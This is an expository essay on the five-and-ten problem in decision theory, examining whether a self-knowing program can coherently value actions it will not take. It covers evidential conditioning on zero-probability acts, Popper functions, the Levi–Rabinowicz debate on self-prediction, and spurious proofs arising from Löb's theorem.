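# Whether a decision procedure can represent the value of actions it will not take

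## The question and the background it needs

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. It cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10. This gets difficult when the agent is a computer program that can reason about its own code. Such a program may be able to work out which bill it will take. It is then hard to say what value it should give to taking the other bill, which it never does.

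Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the trouble that theories of rational choice have with agents who are part of the world they act on, write the problem as a pair of programs. The agent is A(), which outputs 5 or 10. The rest of the world is U():

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

U() returns whatever A() returns, and that number is the agent's payoff. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, and A() can read the source code of both. Slepnev (2010) had already used this kind of set-up in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, where a function world() calls agent(). He asked how to write agent() so that world() returns the highest possible number, whatever world() is.

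The textbook answer to "how should it choose?" runs through two quantities. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome (here, simply the dollars). *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities an option might bring, each weighted by its probability. An envelope with an even chance of holding $0 or $12 has an expected utility of 6, so an agent of this kind would leave it for the $10 bill. In symbols, the value of an action *a* is

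$$V(a)=\sum_{s} P_a(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where *s* runs over the ways the world might be, *P*ₐ(*s*) is the probability of *s* on the supposition that the agent takes *a*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking *a* in that case. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called this value the *desirability* of the action. The agent then takes the argmax, meaning the action at which *V* is highest.

Argmax requires a function that assigns a value to every action, including those the agent goes on to reject. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what would happen on the supposition that the agent takes an action it will not take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the instruction to maximize expected utility identifies a best action only when combined with some method for constructing the situation in which the agent acts otherwise than it does.

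### The view from outside and the view from inside

A reader of the problem can easily find both values by replacing A() with a program that always returns the same number and then running U(). The result is 10 if the program returns 10, and 5 if it returns 5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that swapping agents this way requires having already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder into which different agents can be inserted. They judge that making this division is most of the work.

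"Embedded Agency" uses two characters to illustrate the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from what he does to what he sees, so he can look for the input with the best result. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and which action she takes is one more fact about that environment. She is not given a function like Alexei's. She takes only one action, and she cannot observe how it bears on the rest of the world.

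Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, describes the same gap in terms of control. An ordinary control problem states how the outcome depends on some variable, and solving it means finding the best setting of that variable. But U() is a constant program with no variable. Its text already determines its output, so there seems to be nothing to set.

For this particular U(), the agent could use the reader's method: replace each call to A() in the text with a constant, run the result, and keep whichever constant did best. As the discussion under Slepnev's post shows, this method fails if U() instead calls B(), a differently written program that always returns the same number as A(). The payoff depends on the agent's choice exactly as much as before, but the text now contains no A() to replace. The agent can discover the dependence only by reasoning about what the two programs compute,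 so its own output is again one of the things it must reason about.

Two 2025 papers continue the mathematical work on agents in Emmy's position. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent, in which the same rules explain both what the agent perceives and what it does. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent estimates the consequences of an action by conditional probability, treating the action as evidence about the world.

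Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that the "right" value of an untaken action is an artefact of how people write decision problems, with a place for the agent already marked out. They argue that the puzzle would remain, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and calling the values subjective does not explain what they do.

### The argument that such values are incoherent

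The case against values for untaken actions has five premises:

1. To choose by comparing its options, an agent needs a value for every option, including those it rejects.
2. The agent is a deterministic program, so it has exactly one output.
3. The agent can know its own code and derive that output from it.
4. A false statement about what a given program outputs is logically impossible, and not merely untrue.
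5. Nothing definite follows from an impossible supposition.

If all five hold, an agent that understands itself well enough has no definite value for any action it will not take, so it cannot be choosing by comparing its options.

Premise 1 is the standard picture of deliberation. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), a paper on the physics of agents, counts something as an agent only if it copies its model of the world once for each possible action, models itself performing each action in the corresponding copy, and performs the one with the highest expected utility. Premise 2 is part of the set-up. Soares and Fallenstein start from it in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They remark that the question of what "would happen" if the procedure selected something else looks ill-defined at a glance, even though a decision procedure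 inside its environment has to face it.

A program can contain a complete description of itself, as the claim about self-knowledge (premise 3) requires, by a trick called *quining*. The logician Moss defines a quine as a program that outputs its own text when run without input. The following instruction does the same in English: *Write out the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write out the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."* Anyone who obeys it produces the instruction itself, quotation included. The text consists of a template and a rule for combining the template with a quoted copy of it. Because the rule rebuilds the whole text from the template, there is no infinite nesting. A program can use the same trick to hold its full code as data and study it instead of printing it. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that this is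 always possible.

An agent that has its own source code cannot learn its output simply by running itself. If A() began by simulating A() to the end, the simulation would begin the same way, and A() would never return an answer. The agent can also use *formal proof*. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. The usual system in this literature is *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), a short set of axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of mathematical induction. PA is nominally a theory of the natural numbers only, but programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and any string can be encoded as a number, so "A() halts and returns 5" becomes a statement of arithmetic. Whenever a program halts with some output, PA proves that it does,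 if only by writing out the computation step by step, and also proves that the program returns nothing else. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still uses PA for this purpose. It presents theorems about programs that read each other's source code before acting, and these theorems depend on what PA can prove about itself.

The step-by-step proof records everything the agent does, so the agent cannot finish that proof before it acts. It needs a shorter way to reach the same conclusion, and whether one exists depends on how the agent works. The wiki entry *5-and-10* likewise says that whether an algorithm falls into the problem depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself. Demski and Garrabrant use the case because it exposes a confusion about the consequences of actions, which is present even when the agent knows everything else about the world and only has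 to pick the larger sum. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will be confused by knowing their own actions.

"The coin landed heads" can be false and still describe something that might have happened, but Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* why a false statement about a function's output is impossible. What a fixed function returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, and mathematical facts are the same in every possible situation. If A() returns 5, then "A() returns 10" is impossible in the same way as "7 times 8 is 54". *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, a critique of logical counterfactuals, illustrates the problem with a robot that learns its code is a certain program, takes action X, later simulates the program, and finds that it outputs X. The robot would still like to believe that it could have taken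 Y. But if it had taken Y with the same code and the same observations, a fixed computation would have had a different output from its actual one.

A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is a *counterpossible*, and one about what would follow if a given program had a different output is a *logical counterfactual*. In classical logic, all such conditionals hold because of the *principle of explosion*, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose PA has proved that A() does not return 10, and the agent then supposes that it does. This implies that either A() returns 10 or U() returns 0, since an "or" statement needs only one true half. The theorem rules out the first half, so U() returns 0. The same steps work with any other number in place of 0, such as 10 or a million.

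Standard theories of "would" in ordinary language have a similar result. According to Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles*, they make every counterpossible vacuously true. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is". The two seem incompatible, yet these theories count both as true because whales could not have been fish. Intuitively, though, not all counterpossibles are vacuous. Soares and Fallenstein note that people can reason sensibly about how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve). That reasoning would seem just as sound even after somebody proved that P does not equal NP.

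### Where the replies divide

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so a defender of choice by comparison has to reject one of them. Proposals in the literature differ on which one to reject.

One can deny premise 1, that choosing requires a value for every option. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observes that an agent satisfied with "at least $7" needs only a proof that the action it takes will yield that much, and never has to evaluate the other bill. This helps only in limited cases, because an agent that abandons a fallback option only on proof that something else is better must still compare options, and so faces the same problem.

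Randomness removes the single fixed output (premise 2). An agent that sometimes takes each action at random can observe what each one brings. A larger group of replies targets the agent's ability to derive its output before acting (premise 3). Some prevent the agent from finding the relevant proofs, some make it act contrary to any such proof, and some give it *logical uncertainty*, meaning degrees of belief about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out.

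Others do not dispute the mathematics but question whether the agent's supposition is about a fixed program (premise 4). Kocurek distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm". It can mean the function the agent actually runs, or whichever function the agent would be running in the situation under consideration. On the second reading, "my algorithm outputs 10" is a contingent claim. He adds that this covers most human agents, who do not know their own algorithm, but may not cover an artificial agent that has read its source code. The robot's critic similarly argues that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had, and read, different code.

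The last group accepts the impossible supposition but rejects premise 5, holding that something definite does follow from it. Some members set the algorithm's output by hand in a model and leave the rest unchanged, some reason about *impossible worlds* in which some law of logic fails, and others count only certain proofs.

### What a coherent value has to be

"Incoherent" covers three different complaints, and a proposal can answer one of them while leaving the others untouched.

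The weakest requirement is that the value be *defined*, meaning that the method must give some number for the untaken action. Methods can fail to meet even this requirement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that answers hypothetical queries, warns that if a query contradicts the system's data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid.

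A value should also be *non-trivial*, meaning that the method does not support every other value equally well. Explosion fails this requirement, and the failure can affect what the agent does. The entry *5-and-10* describes an algorithm that looks for statements of the form "if I do X, I get *y*" and takes the action with the highest stated reward. It infers that it will never choose the $5, so "I choose the $5" is false. Because a false statement implies anything, the algorithm then infers that choosing the $5 brings an arbitrarily large reward, and so it takes the $5.

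The hardest requirement is that the values be *reasonable*, which here means that they lead the agent to the better option. Suppose A() assigns 5 to the $5 bill and 0 to the $10 bill, and takes the $5 on that basis. Both values are defined and unique. The agent has also said nothing false, because in classical logic "if A() returns 10, then U() returns 0" is true whenever A() does not return 10. This statement is a *spurious counterfactual*. The agent leaves the $10 because it assigned it a low value, and that value is safe from refutation only because the agent leaves the $10.

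A commenter under Slepnev's post used a more extreme example to show that scoring an agent's beliefs for truth does not help. World() returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is 99 per cent confident that action 1 would return 1 and that action 2 would return 5, so it takes action 2. Both of its conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1.

A belief about an action not taken can be reasonable in this sense without being realistic. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows she will take $10 rather than $5. Asked what would have happened had she taken the $5, she can only suppose that she would have had to be blind. This supposition is absurd but harmless, since she still ranks the $5 lower and takes the $10. A formal agent can hold equally absurd beliefs about the $10, take the $5, and be unable to tell from those beliefs that it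 has made a mistake.

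## Expected utility when the agent is certain what it will do

The general formula for the value of an action leaves open how to find *P*ₐ(*s*), the probability of a state *s* on the supposition that the agent takes *a*. The most common way is to treat the supposition as a piece of news and ask how likely *s* is in the light of it. That is the conditional probability *P*(*s* | *a*), and with it the desirability of an action becomes

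$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,V(a,s)$$

where *V*(*a*, *s*) is the same utility as *u*(*a*, *s*) in the general formula. Kocurek credits the formula to Jeffrey's work of 1965. It belongs to *evidential decision theory*, according to which an agent should do whatever gives it the best evidence of a good outcome.

Conditional probability usually comes from a division:

$$P(s\mid a)=\frac{P(s\ \&\ a)}{P(a)}$$

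Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem thinks it 40 per cent likely that it will take the $10 bill, and is sure that it would then get $10. The probability that it takes the bill and gets $10 is 0.4. Dividing this by the probability that it takes the bill gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, so taking the bill has a value of 10. If the agent thinks it only 0.4 per cent likely that it will take the bill, the division is 0.004/0.004 and the value is still 10. The value should stay the same, because "I am unlikely to do this, so I should not do it" is a bad argument. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply that explains why expected utility does not support this argument. The probabilities in the sum do not depend on how likely the act is.

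The cancelling fails when *P*(*a*) is zero. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, then *P*(*a*) = 0, and *P*(*s* & *a*) must also be 0, because *s* and *a* cannot both happen if *a* never does. Dividing *P*(*s* & *a*) by *P*(*a*) then gives 0/0, which is undefined. The agent can still value the $5 bill at 5, but argmax has no value for the $10 to compare it with. A programmer could rank undefined values below every number, but the agent would then choose whichever bill it was already certain of taking, even if that was the $5.

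An idealized agent could plausibly be certain what it will do. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that obeys it and knows its own source code is certain of its own output. Demski and Garrabrant add that the problem remains even without this assumption of logical omniscience.

### Almost certain

People often reply that no real agent is ever quite certain what it will do. Even an agent that knows its code perfectly cannot know perfectly the hardware that runs it, so *P*(*a*) is always a little above zero and we can divide by it. Philosophers call a similar general principle *regularity*, which says that anything possible has positive probability. Regularity does not require "A() returns 10" to have positive probability if A() returns 5, because it is then impossible. The reply instead relies on the possibility that the machine will pick up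 the $10 bill even though the program cannot return 10.

That does make the value defined. Whether it makes the value reasonable is another matter, and an invented example suggests not. An agent gives itself one chance in a million of taking the $10. It attributes nine tenths of that chance to a hardware fault that swings its arm to the other bill and also loses the money. The remaining tenth comes from a harmless slip, after which it keeps the $10. So

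$$P(\text{gets }0\mid\text{takes }10)=\frac{0.0000009}{0.000001}=0.9$$

and the value of the $10 bill is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The $5 bill is worth 5, and the agent takes it.

The agent's beliefs are also perfectly accurate. It rarely takes the $10, and when it does, something has usually broken. If ten million copies of it faced the same table, about ten would take the $10 bill, and about nine of those would lose the money.

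If an agent with the same hardware and the same faults instead expects to take the $10, nearly all the cases in which it does so are ordinary ones. The chance of losing the money, given that it takes the $10, falls to about one in a million. The expected utility of taking the bill is then just under 10, so the agent takes it. Both agents have the same utilities, hold accurate beliefs and make no mistake in probability, but one gets half as much money as the other.

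Reducing the agent's doubt about what it will do would not help. If the chance of its taking the $10 were one in a billion, and the damaging fault still accounted for nine tenths of that chance, the value of the $10 would still be 1. The value depends only on the fault's share of the chance, and it is below 5 whenever that share is more than half.

Demski and Garrabrant make the point with another story, from Rob Bensinger. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It reasons that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if this reasoning is itself why the agent always goes left, something has gone wrong.

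*P*(*s* | *a*) does not depend on the size of *P*(*a*), but it does depend on what could still cause the action. In the cosmic ray example, the agent's decision against the action rules out the ordinary causes and leaves only malfunction. An agent with an accurate picture of itself can therefore still conclude, "I am not going to do this, so it would go badly." Causal and functional decision theory are attempts to value an action without counting this kind of evidence, and forced exploration is an attempt to keep ordinary cases of the action occurring.

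Other sources of doubt do not solve the problem either. An agent might be unsure whether it is in a five-and-ten problem, but Demski and Garrabrant observe that if it is 95 per cent sure, it can have the usual trouble within that 95 per cent. An agent might also be unsure of its output because it has not finished working it out, as with agents built on logical inductors. Again, a positive probability makes the division possible but does not determine the result.

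### Conditional probability without division

A more direct repair is to stop defining conditional probability by division. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, mentions his long campaign against the ratio definition. One of his reasons is that the probability of *G* given *G* should be 1 even when *G* itself has no probability. He would rather take conditional probability as basic. *Popper functions*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, do this. A Popper function is a two-place function *P*(*x* | *b*) which treats logically equivalent statements alike and obeys two main axioms:

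1. For each condition *b*, either *P*(· | *b*) follows the ordinary rules of probability and gives *b* itself probability 1, or it gives probability 1 to every statement whatever.
2. *P*(*x* & *y* | *b*) = *P*(*x* | *b*) × *P*(*y* | *x* & *b*).

The plain probability of *x* is its probability given a statement that cannot fail, such as "it is raining or it is not". With a condition of that kind as *b*, the multiplication axiom yields

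$$P(\text{takes }10\ \&\ U=0)=P(\text{takes }10)\times P(U=0\mid\text{takes }10)$$

The probability axioms require that *P*(*U* = 0 and takes 10) = *P*(takes 10) × *P*(*U* = 0 | takes 10). When the agent gives taking the $10 a positive probability, dividing both sides by that probability gives the conditional probability. When the agent gives it zero probability, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × *P*(*U* = 0 | takes 10), which is true for any value of the conditional probability. The axioms therefore allow an agent to be certain that it would get nothing if it took the $10.

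A small model proves that no hidden conflict with the axioms rules this out. List three possibilities in order:

1. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
2. It takes the $10 and gets nothing.
3. It takes the $10 and gets $10.

*P*(*x* | *b*) is 1 if *x* is true at the earliest possibility on the list where *b* is true, and 0 if it is not. If *b* is true in none of them, *P*(*x* | *b*) is 1. The multiplication axiom holds. If *x* is true at the first possibility where *b* is true, that is also the first possibility where "*x* and *b*" is true, so both sides agree. If *x* is false there, both sides are 0. In this model the agent is certain of taking the $5, and *P*(*U* = 0 | takes 10) = 1, so taking the $10 has expected utility 0. If the last two possibilities are swapped, it has expected utility 10. Both versions satisfy every axiom and agree on every unconditional probability.

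In both versions the agent is also unconditionally certain that the table pays the face value of whichever bill it takes, because that rule holds in the possibility at the top of the list. It gives up the rule only on the supposition that it takes the $10. Removing the possibility in which the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing would force the right answer of 10, and one could justify removing it on the grounds that U() is a program, so its rule is a matter of logic. But A() is a program too. By the same standard, "A() returns 10" is a contradiction when A() returns 5, so the list should not contain any possibility in which it is true. Then *P*(*U* = 0 | A() returns 10) and *P*(*U* = 10 | A() returns 10) are both 1, which is the principle of explosion again, expressed in probabilities.

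The good answer comes from holding the code of U() fixed while letting the output of A() vary. Doing so divides the agent from the rest of the world, and Demski and Garrabrant regard making that division as most of the difficulty. Popper functions do not provide the division, though they let an agent store a value for an untaken action once it has one.

### Whether an agent can predict its own choice while making it

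All of this assumes that an agent has a probability for each of its own actions, which some philosophers deny. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and Isaac Levi in a series of later works, argued that someone deliberating about a choice should have no *credence* (degree of belief) about which option she will choose. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, the agent has no probability for taking the $10, not even zero, so the question of dividing by that probability does not come up.

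Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes the weak claim that a deliberating agent does not give any of its options probability 0 or 1 from the strong claim that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), accepts the strong claim but restates the weak one as the requirement that each option be a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the agent fully believes rules it out. This requirement does not forbid probability 0. For example, a fair coin tossed forever has probability 1 of landing heads half the time in the long run, but we do not rule out other results.

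The main argument on Spohn and Levi's side concerns bets. A traditional way to measure someone's credence is to ask what she would pay for a bet. If she considers 70 cents a fair price for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. The measure is the ratio of price to prize, and it should not depend on the size of the sums.

Spohn argues that an agent has no betting rate for its own acts. Suppose the five-and-ten agent is offered a bet that costs $12 and pays $18 if it takes the $5. The bet's net gain is $6, so buying it and taking the $5 yields $11. This is more than $10, so the agent should do both. If the bet instead costs $6 and pays $9, the ratio of price to prize is the same, but the net gain is only $3 and the total is $8, so the agent should decline. Its willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the ratio, so it has no betting rate and, if credences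 are betting rates, no credence.

Rabinowicz, who reconstructs the argument in this way, finds that it tacitly assumes the agent is certain of its own rationality. The agent should buy the $12 bet only if it is sure that it will then take the $5, and it can't be sure of that without being certain that it is rational. But an agent that is certain of this and can see which bill is better would also be certain of taking the $10 when nobody offers a bet. That contradicts even the weak claim, which Spohn presumably wants to keep.

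Levi instead considers an agent that prefers the $10 to the $5 and is offered a bet that pays $1 if it takes the $10. The agent can choose to buy the bet and take the $10 together. If the bet costs 99 cents, this leaves the agent a cent better off than taking the $10 alone, and if it costs $1, the agent loses nothing. The bet's fair price is therefore $1, which means the agent has a credence of 1 that it will take the $10. Levi holds that an action is not available to an agent that is certain it will not take it. The $5 is then no longer an option, and since only the best option is left, a principle of rational choice would never rule anything out. To keep such principles from becoming empty, Levi bars the agent from having credences about which option it will choose. He does not say that having them would be incoherent, only that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

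Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to take a package without being willing to take each part of it. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he will not want to accelerate. The agent's credence should show in what it would pay for the bet alone. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the bill, so it cannot consider the bet alone without ceasing to deliberate.

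I think the critics have the stronger argument, though it establishes only a limited conclusion. Hájek points out that he is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, and that his confidence would collapse if someone offered him a million dollars for doing so. The offer would change the credence it was supposed to measure. Bets on one's own acts interfere in the same way, which is a reason to stop equating credences with betting rates, but not a reason to give up the credences. Rabinowicz even describes an arrangement that would avoid the interference. The agent commits to either buying or selling a bet on its act at a stated price, as the other party demands, with no idea which the demand will be. The commitment gives it no motive to act either way, and on one cautious rule for choosing under such ignorance, it should accept only if the price matches its credence. Rabinowicz concedes that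 the required ignorance is very rare.

Hájek also disputes Levi's inference that an action is unavailable to an agent who is certain not to take it. Someone who is certain that she will choose the red wine can still choose the white. And an agent can be certain that it will choose rationally before it knows which choice that is, because it deliberates to find out. This describes a program fairly well, since A() may contain a proof that it will return the output of its argmax step and still have to run that step to compute the output.

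The philosopher James Joyce, who answered Levi in 2002, thinks that a deliberating agent has better evidence than any onlooker about what it will do, because its evidence includes its own will. His later talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), uses a model of deliberation from Brian Skyrms in which the agent repeatedly revises the probabilities of its acts. One version of the rule multiplies the probability of each act by its current utility and divides by the average utility over all the acts. If the five-and-ten agent starts at one half for each bill, the average is 7.5, and the probability of taking the $10 rises to 0.5 × 10/7.5, or two thirds. It then rises to four fifths, then eight ninths. The probability of taking the $5 falls each time but does not reach zero at any step, as Joyce requires, because he stipulates that a poor option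 must not drop out of consideration all at once.

In the five-and-ten problem, this rule improves on 0/0 because the agent can finish comparing the actions before it becomes certain which one it will take. But the rule takes the utilities 10 and 5 as inputs, and Joyce computes his utilities with causal decision theory. With Jeffrey's values from the hardware example instead, 5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10, the first revision cuts the chance of taking the $10 from one in a million to about one in five million.

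Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether agents can assign probabilities to their own choices is verbal. Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by their effect on choices among gambles, in effect places an agent in front of a bank of switches. The settings she chooses reveal her credences about everything else. A gamble on how she will set a switch only adds a prize for setting it that way, so the model can't assign her a credence about the setting. Joyce counts as a belief what Ramsey would have counted as an intention. Liu and Price say both sides accept that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. The verbal question matters less for a program, since one can inspect the code to see whether the program stores a probability for its own output and whether its choice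 depends on that probability.

### What each side needs for the untaken action

If Spohn and Levi are right, Jeffrey's own theory fails, as Levi says, because it gives an unconditional probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's acts. We are left with a theory in which the agent has *P*(*s* | *a*) without *P*(*a*). Rabinowicz thinks little is lost by this, and Ramsey had already remarked that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*, when *p* is something one is about to decide. So the untaken action can have a value. But *P*(*s* | *a*) is now a basic part of the agent's beliefs rather than a ratio of unconditional probabilities, so the value is as unconstrained as it was with Popper functions.

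The ban on credences also spreads. For any event *E* whose probability depends on whether the agent does *a*, Rabinowicz notes that

$$P(a)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid\text{not-}a)}{P(E\mid a)-P(E\mid\text{not-}a)}$$

An agent with a credence in *E*, and credences in *E* given *a* and given not-*a*, could calculate the forbidden credence in its own act. If *E* is "U() returns 10", the conditional probabilities are 1 and 0, and *P*(*a*) equals *P*(*E*), so the agent is also forbidden a credence about how much money it will get. Hájek makes a similar complaint about a twin who always chooses as he does. Likewise, if a second program B() always returns the same number as A(), the agent could have no credence about the output of B(), although B() is just another object in its world.

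On Levi's view, an act ruled out by the agent's full beliefs is not an option, so an agent that has become certain it will take the $5 needs no value for the $10. This would answer the argument that such values are incoherent by rejecting the demand for a value for every option in the original problem. But it leaves an agent that became certain of the wrong bill with nothing to correct, and it does not explain how a program that can derive its own output is supposed to avoid deriving it. One reading that Rabinowicz offers in defense of the strong claim comes closer to a design, in which the part of the mind that forms credences may have a prediction of the act, but the part that chooses has no access to it.

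If Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, an agent can have credences about its own actions, and Jeffrey's formula works as long as those credences are above zero. The values are then only as good as the agent's account of why it would ever take the action, as the hardware example showed. Hájek insists that an agent can be certain it will not take an action and still be able to take it. Such an action needs a value, but the ratio in Jeffrey's formula cannot provide one when the credence is zero. Rabinowicz requires the ratio rule only when the action's probability is positive, which leaves its value at zero probability open.

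Rabinowicz also responds to Spohn's complaint that credences about one's own acts have no practical use. He suggests that an agent can use them to save effort, by thinking less about options that look unattractive and that it is unlikely to choose anyway. This is sensible for people, but the agent that values the $10 at 1 and gives itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking it would then spend almost no time checking whether that value was right.

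## Valuing actions by formal proof

An agent can also try to prove what an action would bring. To score an action *a*, it searches Peano Arithmetic for a proof of a sentence of the form

$$A()=a\;\rightarrow\;U()=u$$

and, if it finds one, gives *a* the value *u*. For the $10 bill the sentence is "if A() returns 10, then U() returns 10". The proof takes a few lines, because the sentence follows from the text of U() whatever A() turns out to do.

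The arrow stands for *material implication*, the "if" of ordinary mathematical logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If A() returns 5, every sentence of this form about the $10 is therefore true, whatever value it gives, so their truth doesn't determine what taking the $10 is worth. But the agent acts on what it proves, and it may never prove most of these sentences.

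Slepnev's agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* works this way. It collects every sentence of this form that it can prove within a maximum proof length, and returns the action paired with the highest *u*. It does not need to be told where it is in the world, so it can handle a U() that calls the differently written B(), as long as PA can prove that B() and the agent return the same action.

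The highest value the agent finds has to be correct. If it proved "A() = 5 → U() = 1,000" and nothing higher, it would take the $5. That would make "A() = 5" true, but U() would return 5, so PA would have proved something false. A comment under the post extends the argument to the lower values. If PA proved two different payoffs for the $5, it would also prove that A() does not return 5, and therefore every payoff for the $5, including 1,000. So, leaving aside proofs too long for the search, the agent finds just one value for each bill.

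The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This is fortunate, because an agent that could prove "I will find 5 for one bill and 10 for the other, so I will take the $10" would have refuted "A() = 5", and could then prove any claim about what follows from taking the $5.

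Another commenter points out that the argument shows the agent really gets $10 by taking the $10, but not that it would have got $5 by taking the $5. The commenter thinks this second claim has no clear meaning outside the algorithm.

### A valid proof that leads to the $5

A small change to the program is enough to ruin it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for a single sentence covering both bills:

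```
A():
    for a long time, look for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y: return 5
    else:                    return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10. If its proof search is long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $5 is not better.

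The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *P*, if PA proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", then PA proves *P*. With □*P* for "*P* is provable in PA", this is

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\;\rightarrow\;\Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*" (□*P* → *P*) only for those *P* that it proves anyway. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this for every *P*, even though the claim is only that PA can be trusted. The theorem follows from Gödel's. If PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA with "not *P*" added as an axiom proves that *P* is not provable in PA, which amounts to proving that the enlarged theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. So "not *P*" contradicts PA, which means that PA proves *P*.

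For the agent above, let *P* be the statement "if A() returns 5, then U() returns 5, and if A() returns 10, then U() returns 0". The derivation is as follows.

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of *P* in its search. Here *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so *x* > *y* and the agent returns 5.
3. U() returns whatever A() returns, so U() returns 5. That makes the first half of *P* true.
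4. A() does not return 10. That makes the second half of *P* true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Steps 1 to 4 used only the text of the two programs, so PA can carry them out, and PA proves □*P* → *P*.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Step 2 treats "provable" as if it meant "provable within the time the agent has". Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length make the argument valid if the time limit is high enough.

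The second half of *P* is a spurious counterfactual, and Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of *P* a *spurious proof*. The agent could also easily prove the sensible sentence, with *x* = 5 and *y* = 10. It may well have found that proof already, but its program only checks whether any proof assigns a higher value to taking the $5. Slepnev's agent would have compared all the values it had found and taken the $10.

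Demski and Garrabrant stress that the error is also stable. More thinking does not correct it, because the agent needed a lot of thinking to make it.

### Why the order of search matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly by having their program treat the two bills differently: a proof can only lead it to take the $5. An agent that treated the bills equally would look for any proof that assigns a payoff to each bill, stop at the first one, and take whichever bill that proof ranks higher. Its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs before long ones, it would take the $10, because the sensible sentence can be proved from the text of U() in a few lines, whereas the spurious one needs a longer proof that uses Löb's theorem.

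This works only because U() is so simple. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how it can fail. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this type. In its example, the agent does not search for proofs itself but receives one from a second program, Q(). If the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action. Q() is malicious and looks only for a proof that taking the $5 yields 5 and that doing anything else yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, Q() finds it and the agent takes the $5, which makes both halves of the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist. An agent can therefore be led to take the worse action even if every argument it receives is valid.

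A spurious proof can lead the agent to take the $5 even when nobody is malicious. Suppose U() runs a long calculation before it pays out on the $10. A genuine proof that the $10 yields 10 has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it shows that the agent never takes the $10 and so never triggers the calculation. The genuine proof therefore becomes longer than the spurious one, which stays about the same length, and an agent that tries short proofs first takes the $5. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ends by paying 0 instead of 10, the agent is right to take the $5, but it may do so because of the spurious proof.

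*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies exactly which search orders are dangerous for one class of agents. For each action in turn, such an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, and that PA can prove which payoff the action taken leads to.

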